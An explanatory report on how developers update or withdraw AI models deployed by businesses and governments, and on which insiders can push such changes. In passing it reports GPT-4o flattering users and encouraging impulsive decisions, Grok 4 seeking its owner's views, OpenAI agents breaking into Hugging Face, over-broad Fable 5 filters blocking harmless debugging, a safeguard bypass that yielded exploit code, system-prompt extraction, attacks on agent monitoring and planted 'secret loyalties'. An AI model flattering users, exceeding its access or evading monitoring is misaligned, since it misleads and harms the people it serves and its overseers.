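# Control over updates to AI models deployed in businesses and government

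## What a model update is and how it reaches a customer

AI models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude take in text and produce text in reply. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models, and businesses and governments pay to use them. The company that trained a model is called its developer. After a customer has built its work around a model, the developer can often still change how the model behaves by replacing it with a newer one, editing the instructions that steer it, or altering the software around it. Any way of making such a change is called an update channel.

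Most updates are routine. A developer releases a better model and retires an older one. How much this matters to a customer depends on what the customer relies on the model to do.

A government agency that pays housing and disability benefits might receive several thousand claims a week and use AI agents, set up by a contractor, to sort them. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. Here, each agent opens a claim, looks up the applicant's income in a database and moves the file into one of three queues: pay, refuse, or pass to a caseworker. Nobody reads the files in the first two queues before the decision letters go out, so the model's output decides those claims, whereas a person using a chatbot can read its answer and ignore it.

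### Weights, prompts and version names

The model itself is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets in training. To produce a reply, software combines the text so far with the weights and computes a probability for each word fragment that might come next. It then picks one fragment, a step called sampling, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Processing claims does not change the weights, so the agents use the same ones until someone installs a different set.

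A bank or a law firm may be using the same weights. They become a sorter of benefit claims mainly through the system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's text and that the user usually does not see. The agency's contractor might write: "Sort each claim into one of three queues. If a document is missing, pass the claim to a caseworker." If the contractor deletes the second sentence, claims with missing documents may start going to the other two queues instead of to a caseworker, even though the weights have not changed.

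The contractor may not be the only one writing instructions. In a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) used the source of each message to settle conflicts between them. "Platform" messages come from OpenAI, "developer" messages from whoever built the application (here the contractor, not the company that trained the model), and "user" messages from the people using the application. OpenAI has since described a fairly small set of hard rules that neither application builders nor users can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. The agency therefore controls its own prompt but not everything that steers the model.

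Each time an agent handles a claim, the agency's software sends a request that names a model, using either a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a dated version whose weights the developer says it will not change. An alias is a name that the developer can point to a newer snapshot without any action by the customer. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 as a snapshot and claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. Calling one named snapshot is known as version pinning, and it lets the customer decide when to move to another version.

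Customers cannot always tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with the 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but is a snapshot. OpenAI's gpt-5.6 has a similar name but is an alias for gpt-5.6-sol, according to a July entry in OpenAI's *Changelog*.

Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model name, but it can still change the software that serves a pinned model, including the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers (separate programs that screen for harmful use) and the sampling step. Anthropic describes the resulting differences in behavior as minor and occasional. It also tells customers that if a pinned model behaves unexpectedly, such a change is the most likely cause.

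### Developer-hosted models

The same model can reach the agency in several ways, and who can change the agents' behavior depends largely on which one the agency chose. In the simplest arrangement, the agency's software sends each claim over a network to the developer's servers, which send back a reply. The developer holds the weights, and the agency never has a copy. The contractor writes the system prompt, subject to any higher-ranking instructions from the developer.

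If the agency calls an alias, the developer decides when a new version goes live and the agency's claims start going to different weights. Pinning a snapshot leaves that decision to the agency until the developer retires the snapshot. Anthropic gives every model name its own retirement schedule.

Buying through a cloud company does not by itself change any of this. Anthropic's guide *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a service that customers buy through AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS handles sign-in and billing, while Anthropic operates the system that runs the model. Amazon would bill the agency, but the model would still be developer-hosted.

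### Models hosted by a cloud company

AWS also sells Claude through Amazon Bedrock, where AWS operates the whole system. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS keeps a separate account in each region for each developer whose models it offers. The developer delivers its model, and AWS copies the developer's software into that account. The developer cannot enter the account, so it has no access to the logs or to customers' prompts and replies.

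In this form the cloud company, AWS, holds the weights. The contractor still writes the system prompt. The developer has no access to the running system, so AWS is the only outside party in an obvious position to add to that prompt. The developer still influences the model through the training it did before delivery, including any training on which instructions take priority.

The timing of a new version depends on the cloud company's rules and the customer's settings. On Bedrock, customers have to switch to a new version themselves. For models added on or after September 7, 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* promises six months' notice before retirement for most models and 45 days for others. Requests fail after the retirement date, and AWS warns that "migration will not happen automatically". If an agency ignored the notices, its claims would pile up unsorted, so the failure would be easy to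 notice.

The developer can still influence that date. OpenAI's own retirement terms apply to GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model on Bedrock, and they allow exceptions to the usual notice for safety or compliance. AWS sets no separate minimum period for the model. OpenAI could therefore decide when the agency must stop using a model that runs on Amazon's servers.

Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, leaves more to the customer's settings. In its guidance for government customers, a standard deployment has one of three upgrade policies:

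- The customer opts out of automatic upgrades. The deployment keeps its version until retirement and then stops working.
- The deployment moves whenever Microsoft makes a newer version the default.
- The deployment stays put until its version expires and then moves by itself.

In Microsoft's example, a GPT-4o deployment switches from the August 2024 version to the November 2024 version with no action by the customer. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default, and customers can switch back to the previous major version until Microsoft retires it. The benefits agency may well have picked its update policy from a menu when the contractor first set up the agents, and not thought about it since.

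### Customer-held copies

A customer-held copy runs in an environment that the customer or its contractor controls and the developer cannot reach. The U.S. military's use of Claude is unusually well documented because it became the subject of a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Department of War. The undisputed facts appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic supplies the model to the department or a main contractor and has no further part in the deployment. It cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model or see the department's prompts. The cloud providers and the department test each new Claude model before it goes into use, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. Because cloud companies have a role here too, this form is not completely separate from the previous one.

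Under this arrangement, the benefits agency or its contractor would hold the weights, write the system prompt and decide when a new version goes live. The developer could not edit that prompt while the agents were working.

The most isolated copies run on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet. Google made its Gemini models generally available in this form in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Sambi (2026), a vice president at Google, says the air-gapped product runs on hardware that Google supplies. Google also has a connected version, which runs on the customer's own machines. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes these models as running inside "confidential virtual machines", which shield a running program even from whoever owns the computer.

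That shielding limits what a customer can do with a copy it holds. Cirrascale, a cloud company that works with Google, announced a single-server version of Gemini in April 2026, and its chief executive described the design in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). The model exists only in the server's temporary memory, so it disappears when the server loses power, and the customer can neither extract nor inspect the weights. To load a new version, the server connects briefly to Google over a private line. For customers who can never allow a connection, Cirrascale replaces the server with one that has the new model on it. This account comes from a vendor that was about to sell the product, but it shows how an update can reach a customer without a network connection.

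Contracts can also limit a customer's choice of when to update. Under Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, a customer that runs the system itself must install each new software release within 30 days of Google's notice. The clause mentions only software, which Google defines separately from its models, so it is unclear whether the rule covers new versions of Gemini. The models remain Google's confidential information, and a government customer must delete them when its order ends. Google also offers to operate the air-gapped system itself. The machines would then be in the agency's building but run by Google, an arrangement quite different from the agency holding its own copy.

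### How this differs from ordinary software

Organizations have dealt with vendors' updates for decades, so part of this is familiar. An accounting program that runs on its vendor's servers can change for every client on the same night, and so can a developer-hosted model that customers reach through an alias. One set of weights might be used to sort an agency's claims, answer a bank's customers and draft a law firm's letters at the same time, and replacing it would change all three services. A copy hosted by a cloud company also serves many customers, though each may have its own upgrade setting. A copy held by a customer serves only that customer and anyone it gives access to.

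Nobody can find out what a model will do by reading its weights. When a vendor patches an ordinary program, an engineer can compare the old and new code and work out what will happen differently. If someone had added a rule to refuse claims from one district, a careful reviewer could find the line. A model's weights are a list of numbers and contain no such line. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded as undisputed that Anthropic cannot update Claude like conventional software and has to train a new model, which completely replaces the old one. The agency would learn nothing useful about housing claims by comparing the old and new weights. Claude is not unusual in this respect, and the government conceded in the same case that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

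A system prompt, by contrast, is plain text, and anyone who has access to it can read it.

People judge the weights by testing them. The department's evaluators give a model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with an established baseline and with human responses. The benefits agency could similarly keep 500 old claims that caseworkers had decided, run them through a new version and count the disagreements. It would then know how the new version sorts those 500 claims, but it would have to infer how the version sorts others.

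### Insiders and the two questions

The agency has delegated some of its decisions to a model that people in another organization may be able to change. The form of deployment affects both how much power the update channel gives insiders at the developer and what limits that power. An engineer who can alter a developer-hosted model within hours may have no way to change a copy held by the customer.

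Here, "insider" means anyone with authorized access at the developer, from an engineer to the chief executive or a controlling owner. Even an owner who has never touched the software can tell the people who work on it what to change. The definition excludes staff at a cloud company that hosts the model, even though on a service like Bedrock they operate the servers and the developer's own engineers do not.

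## How a developer changes the behavior of deployed models

A developer can change a deployed model's behavior by editing its system prompt, sending requests to a different model or setting, adding or loosening filters, replacing the weights, or withdrawing the model. Some of these changes take effect within hours, and others come with months of notice. An organization like the benefits agency can run its 500 old claims through a new version only if it knows that one is coming.

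### Editing the system prompt

A developer writes the system prompts for its own products, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code. Editing a prompt requires no training, so the change can go live within hours. OpenAI did this as a stopgap in April 2025, after an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the prompt late on a Sunday night and began restoring the older model on Monday.

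A prompt edit can also do unintended damage. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt because the model tended to write at length. The instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool uses and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no problem in several weeks of internal testing, and the instruction went live with the new model on April 16. Anthropic later ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. On one test, the instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

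These figures come from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which explains a run of complaints that the product had become worse. The prompt edit can account for only a small part of the complaints. Anthropic was already investigating complaints in early March, about six weeks before the edit, and it traced the earlier ones to a default setting and a software bug. The 3% figure comes from a single test, which Anthropic does not name.

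The three faults affected Claude Code, the office assistant Claude Cowork, and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit that customers use to build their own agents. A contractor who had built the benefits agents with this toolkit might therefore have seen them behave differently that spring. The faults did not affect Anthropic's API, which a customer's own software uses to send requests directly to the model.

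API customers write their own system prompts, although a developer can rank its own instructions above theirs, as OpenAI does with platform messages. In June 2026 OpenAI told customers who had stored prompts on its servers to move the text into their own code. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists November 30 as the closing date for the storage feature. On Bedrock and in copies of a model held by customers, the developer alone cannot edit the prompt.

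Users of ChatGPT cannot normally read its system prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that, after the flattery episode, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing it. He compared the prompts from before and after OpenAI restored the older model, and pointed to changes that could have caused the flattery. OpenAI blames the training instead. Because OpenAI had also edited the prompt to reduce the flattery, some of the differences may have been part of the fix.

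Once someone has identified an edit to a system prompt as the cause of a problem, undoing it only requires restoring the old text. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to release riskier changes gradually.

### Sending requests to another model or setting

Software between the customer and the model chooses which model answers a request and with what settings. In Claude Code, one of these settings is effort, which controls how long the model reasons before it replies. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because high effort sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had given slightly worse answers with much shorter waits.

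Anthropic explained the lower default in a message inside Claude Code, and users could switch back with a short command. Some complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic added reminders that they could change the setting, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7, almost five weeks after lowering it.

The software bug came from a change that Anthropic released on March 26 to save time and money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it took each step. The change was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the program kept clearing it at every later turn. The model continued to work but gradually lost the record of its reasons, and users noticed that it forgot things and repeated itself.

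The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several rounds of testing. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause, and it released a fix on April 10. Each of the three faults had affected different users on different dates, so the complaints looked like a general decline, which Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce at first. The benefits agency sees only the model's replies, so it would have had much less evidence than Anthropic's engineers, who had access to the code.

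Routing can also send a request to a different model. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has filters for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When a filter blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user receives a notice, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). AWS describes the same fallback for customers who use Fable 5 through Bedrock, so this routing also works on a cloud company's servers. If a customer holds its own copy of a model, the customer or its contractor controls where each request goes.

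### Adding or loosening filters

Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names, with different safeguards. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic released it to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. These partners can get help with tasks that the filters would block for Fable 5 customers.

Most of the filters are safety classifiers. Anthropic sets them to block requests that are clearly dangerous, requests that could be for either attack or defense, and some that are probably harmless. It calls this last group a safety margin, because blocking some harmless requests makes borderline ones less likely to get through. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model. The developer can change what customers can do by widening or narrowing the margin, without changing the model's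 weights.

Anthropic tightened the filters at the end of June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way around them. It trained a new classifier in less than three weeks. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, and acknowledges that it also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

BridgeMind, an outside group that runs coding tests on AI models, repeated its tests with the new filter in place and reported that Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 and its score for reorganizing code from 73.6 to 38.4. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* gives these figures and notes that nobody has independently verified them. BridgeMind blames the filter for sending too many tasks to Opus 4.8. If so, Opus 4.8 should score about the same on these tests, which would be simple to check.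 Debugging is also the kind of work that the new filter is most likely to interrupt, so the figures are weak evidence of how Fable 5 would sort housing claims.

A customer will probably notice when a developer tightens a filter, because requests that used to work start to fail or go to another model. Loosening a filter is much harder to notice, because the agency's claims would get the same answers as before, and only someone who tried a forbidden request would find that the model now allowed it.

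A developer can change a filter on its own servers at any time. On Bedrock, AWS would presumably have to install the new filter. A filter on a copy held by the customer can change only when the customer or its contractor installs an update. Whoever runs the servers can easily restore the old filter, though a developer that tightened the filter for safety reasons may prefer to train a more accurate one.

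### Replacing the weights

New weights can change everything about a model at once, and a developer can install them without changing the model's name. ChatGPT users received five major updates to GPT-4o, each with new training, in the year after its release in May 2024. The last one, in April 2025, made the model flatter people, and OpenAI has explained in unusual detail how the update went wrong.

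To make an update, OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and trains it on examples of good answers. It then has the model write replies to many prompts, scores each reply, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The scores come from several reward signals, which measure things like whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. How much each signal counts strongly influences how the finished model behaves.

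For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings probably increased the flattery because people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. Besides flattering people, the new model encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions.

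OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but none of the tests measured flattery. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was a poor safeguard against flattery because it checked whether users liked the model, and OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked.

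The new model started to reach users on Thursday, April 24, and the rollout finished the next day. OpenAI began to reverse it on Monday, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. The flattering model was therefore in use for up to five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

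A change in a model's behavior over time is often called drift. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Between them, accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, but the June version did better on questions that required several steps of research. OpenAI shut down the March version in March 2026 and scheduled the June version to close that October, so outsiders can no longer repeat the comparison through the standard API.

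ChatGPT users received the April 2025 update without doing anything. When other customers get new weights depends on the model alias, upgrade policy or installation process they use.

### Withdrawing a model

When a developer withdraws a model, requests to it fail and customers have to choose another. Most withdrawals are planned retirements of older models to free up computers for newer ones. Developers publish minimum notice periods for API customers.

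Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model. Every retirement Anthropic announced between December 2025 and September 2026 came with 60 to 62 days' notice, including that of claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, scheduled for November 30, 2026. Some earlier notice periods were longer. Claude Opus 3 had just over six months' notice in 2025, and in August of that year *Model Deprecations* stated a minimum of six months, with a footnote.

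These dates apply where Anthropic runs the service, including the Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft's Foundry. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own dates, so a government agency could have different deadlines for the same model depending on where it bought access.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, three months for specialized versions and as little as two weeks for models it labels as previews. Under an exception for safety or compliance, it offers only "as much notice as reasonably possible". In October 2026 OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. Both appear to be generally available, and OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter notice where it lists the dates. Some customers may be able to keep a model past its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity.

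Advance notice gives a customer time to test a replacement, but the developer's recommendation may change in the meantime. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-5 in December, and that summer it recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement. By November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. A contractor that had already tested GPT-5.6 Sol on an agency's old claims would have had to decide whether to test again.

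People who use a model inside ChatGPT can lose it much sooner than API customers. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29, 2026, that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT 15 days later, on February 13, with no change to the API, where the model was then due to remain for another eleven months. According to OpenAI's help pages, business customers kept it until April 3 inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular tasks. Similarly, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026 but had an API shutdown date of April 2027. The notice given to ChatGPT users has also varied by model. The Decoder, a news site, reported in 2026 that OpenAI was giving 90 days for o3 and 30 days for GPT-4.5.

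Developers have sometimes reversed or delayed a withdrawal after users complained. OpenAI disrupted people's work when it removed several older models from ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5 in 2025. VentureBeat reported that it brought some of them back after users objected. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions in July 2026 and charge for it by use. It gave existing subscribers a few more days after a backlash, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026).

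### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5's withdrawal was also the fastest documented in detail so far for a major model. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, the company received a US government order barring foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

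The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring it to get permission before giving any foreign national access to the model, Ghaffary and Eastland reported for Bloomberg in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it complied by cutting off all users, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Ghaffary and Eastland noted that the order raised legal questions about whether the government can use export controls in this way.

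The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic called this a narrow finding and said several weaker models, including ones from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws. Most of the public detail about the dispute comes from Anthropic, which was losing business and had reason to play down the risk. The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail.

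Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, had a script send Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute that evening. Willison (2026) recorded a normal reply just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time and an error at 9:59, less than five hours after Anthropic received the order. The error message told him to use Opus 4.8 instead.

The withdrawal also reached customers whose requests never went to Anthropic's servers. AWS announced on June 12 that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic could not enter AWS's accounts, but AWS did what it asked. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists June 9, 2027, as the model's earliest possible end-of-life date on Bedrock. Such a date limits ordinary retirement, but customers cannot rely on it in an emergency.

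Customers could do little except switch to another model or wait. Anthropic's other models still worked, so an agency whose contractor had prepared a fallback could have moved to Opus 4.8 by changing the model name in its requests, though it would not have had time to test the replacement on its own claims. Without a fallback, all of an agency's requests would have failed. US customers could not regain access by proving their nationality, and customers abroad depended on a foreign government's decision. Canadians regained access to Fable 5 only after the US government lifted the order (Riehl, 2026, *Canadians can once again access Anthropic’s Fable after US lifts ban*).

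The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had added the new classifier and agreed to work with the government on standards for future models. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1. Anthropic gave no date for restoring access through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft, but promised to do so as quickly as possible.

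### The five kinds of change compared

| Change | What the developer alters | Speed in documented cases | Deployment forms it reaches | What customers see | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the system prompt | Hidden instructions | Same night for ChatGPT in 2025 | The developer's own products; API customers through higher-ranking instructions; cloud-hosted models only with the host's help; no customer-held copies | Usually nothing | Restore the old text |
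| Sending requests elsewhere | The model or setting that handles a request | No published time for the switch itself; the lower effort setting lasted almost five weeks | Developer-hosted models; cloud-hosted models if the host applies the rule; no customer-held copies | A notice for Claude Code's effort setting and Fable 5's fallback; possibly nothing in other cases | Restore the old rule or default |
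| Adding or loosening filters | Programs that screen requests and replies | Under three weeks to train Fable 5's new classifier | Developer-hosted models; cloud-hosted models through the host; customer-held copies only when someone installs an update | Blocked requests after tightening; usually nothing after loosening | Restore the old filter or train a better one |
| Replacing the weights | The model itself | Two days to roll out the GPT-4o update | The developer's own products and aliases at once; pinned snapshots at retirement; cloud-hosted models by the host's rules and the customer's settings; customer-held copies on installation | Different answers, sometimes with no announcement | Bring back the old weights, which took about 24 hours for GPT-4o |
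| Withdrawing the model | Access to the model | Under five hours for Fable 5; usually 60 days to six months for planned API retirements | Developer-hosted models; cloud-hosted models at the developer's request; no remote shutdown of customer-held copies | Failed requests | Restore access, which took 19 days for Fable 5 |

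## Who inside a company can push a change, and who can stop it

A change to a deployed model begins when an employee edits something, perhaps a line in a system prompt or the reward signals for a training run. The developer's own rules determine who must approve the change before it reaches customers. Outsiders mostly learn about these rules when something goes wrong.

### From proposal to release

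Releasing new model weights involves many people. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that flattered users even though some expert testers had doubts about it, so the testers could evidently give advice but not block the release. OpenAI later called the release a mistake but did not say who had approved it.

A system prompt is text that one person can edit in a minute. The usual safeguard, borrowed from ordinary software, is two-person approval. A second employee must read and accept the change before it goes live, and a log records who wrote it, who accepted it and when. Reviewers still miss things. The bug that made Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning got past human and automated review at Anthropic, though nobody had tried to hide it. An employee who wanted to do harm could describe an edit as a minor fix, and a busy reviewer might well accept it.

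Companies also need a way to make changes quickly in an emergency. OpenAI edited ChatGPT's prompt late on a Sunday night to make the model less flattering, so someone had the authority to approve a change at short notice. Someone with that authority and bad intentions could presumably make a harmful change just as quickly. OpenAI did not say who approved the edit or whether anyone reviewed it afterwards.

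Developers have published more about protecting weights than about protecting prompts. In May 2025 Anthropic said that it required two people to authorize access to model weights. That rule mainly guards against theft, and an employee can edit a system prompt without access to the weights. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a criticism from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the framework Anthropic wrote to comply with California's AI law has no binding provisions on internal deployments, meaning the company's own use of its models. If he is right, the framework does little to govern the models that help Anthropic's staff write and check changes.

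Logs help only if someone reads them and nobody can get around them. In early 2026, a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, did the same at OpenAI that autumn with a similar result. Both exercises tested the monitoring of agents, and a company may watch its employees more closely. But the attacker at Anthropic was an outsider who needed only three weeks, and an employee could have years to learn how the monitoring works.

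### A lone employee, a small team and the leadership

Suppose the benefits agency uses a developer-hosted model, and an engineer at the developer wants the agency's AI agents to refuse more claims from one district. The contractor writes the agency's system prompt, so the engineer would have to add a higher-ranking instruction or interfere with the software that handles requests. Two-person approval makes this hard because the engineer has to deceive a colleague or get around the review, and others may later identify the engineer from the log.

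A small team can push a change through more easily than one person can, because its members can approve one another's work. Two-person approval restrains the team only if the second person comes from outside it, and a log restrains the team only if somebody else keeps it. A team that runs training can also put the behavior it wants into the model's weights, where a reviewer of prompts would never see it. Researchers call a model's hidden disposition to serve one person or group a "secret loyalty".

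The chief executive or a controlling owner can change a model without bypassing the company's controls. The executive asks for a change, an engineer writes it, a reviewer accepts it and the log records an authorized edit. Leaders can also rewrite the review rules or replace the reviewers. Their power is limited because they need other people to do the work, and those people can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist.

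This dependence on staff may be shrinking. In criticizing Anthropic, Calvin cites the company's own estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. An executive who can tell AI agents to write and test a change needs fewer willing engineers, although somebody still has to give the agents access to the live system.

### Grok and the unauthorized edits

The best public evidence about insiders comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In February 2025, Grok briefly stopped showing results that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said a former OpenAI employee had changed the prompt without approval (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

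This edit favored the company's owner. Babuschkin's explanation may well be true, but "unauthorized" was xAI's own description, and outsiders could not see who, if anyone, had approved the edit.

In the early hours of May 14, 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt again. Grok began to bring up "white genocide", the claim that white people in South Africa are victims of a genocide, in replies to unrelated questions. Users were the first to notice, and the problem lasted a few hours before xAI restored the earlier prompt. In a May 16 statement reported by The Decoder, xAI called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that violated its internal guidelines and core values.

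xAI already had a review process, and whoever made the edit circumvented it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. How they did so remains unknown. xAI did not explain how an unauthorized person got such extensive access or why nobody at the company noticed at once, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out. It did not name the person either. The gap could have been a technical flaw, a shared password or a senior employee with permission to skip review, and each of these would need a different remedy.

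The edit to Grok was easy to catch because it made Grok bring up South Africa with users who had asked about something else, and thousands of people could compare screenshots. An edit that slightly slanted Grok's answers only when users asked about South Africa might have gone undetected for much longer.

xAI promised three remedies:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.
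- It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without a review.
- It would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and catch problems that automated systems missed.

xAI kept the promise about publication for at least the first two months. In July 2025 *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions* described a new version of the prompt on GitHub. A published prompt has an obvious limitation, however, because the public sees the text that xAI uploads and cannot confirm that Grok is running it. When heise online looked at the published versions after the May incident, it found mostly technical instructions and no trace of the edit.

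The other two promises are harder to check because they concern what happens inside xAI. If the monitoring team existed by July, it did not prevent the next episode, when Grok posted racist replies and xAI had to reverse changes to the prompt. It may have shortened that episode, but xAI has not shown that it did.

### Grok and the authorized edits

xAI itself made the July changes to Grok. Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke" and said he was working on it. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on July 8 that xAI had then told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. Another instruction encouraged it to be politically incorrect. Grok had told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

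No review process would have stopped these edits, because the owner wanted them. The extra checks xAI had promised in May applied to employees who acted without permission.

The New York Times measured the effect by asking Grok 41 political questions through its API. The questions came from NORC, a survey research center at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters attached the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, which in effect recreated older versions of the chatbot. According to a summary by FlowingData (2025), a site about data and charts, xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half of the questions to the right by July 11, mostly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

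The method isolates the effect of the prompt well, because the reporters could change the instructions and compare the answers. It would not show the effect of changes to the weights unless the old weights were still available. With 41 questions, "a third" means about 14 answers, and a chatbot's answers can vary from one attempt to the next. The shift to the right looks real to me only on economic and government questions, and I would not rely much on the exact proportions.

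Grok's owner wanted it to be more conservative, but the prompt edits moved it right on some subjects and left on others, so a few lines in a prompt are a crude way to steer a model's opinions. Prompt edits also do not reach every customer. xAI has a separate version for businesses called "Unprompted Grok", and a company using it would presumably have avoided the July edits.

After xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the model sometimes searched X for the opinion of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering questions about its views on controversial subjects. It had not been instructed to do this. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI explained that the model had inferred that it should agree with Musk or the company. xAI changed the system prompt to stop the behavior. If the explanation is right, a reviewer who read every edit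 to the prompt would not have found the problem, because no edit caused it.

### Outside evaluators with desks in the building

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting independent evaluators work inside AI companies. They would have desks, badges, company computers and access similar to that of the company's own risk teams, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They could talk to employees and publish their findings. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but could not cut a finding because it was unfavorable. Amodei compared the evaluators to supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same, according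 to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

Anthropic has gone further in carrying this out. By October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Two other evaluators, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and Accenture's AI business Faculty, have more limited arrangements.

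METR is willing to publish criticism. In its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) wrote: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Its objections included the small sample in a survey that Anthropic relied on.

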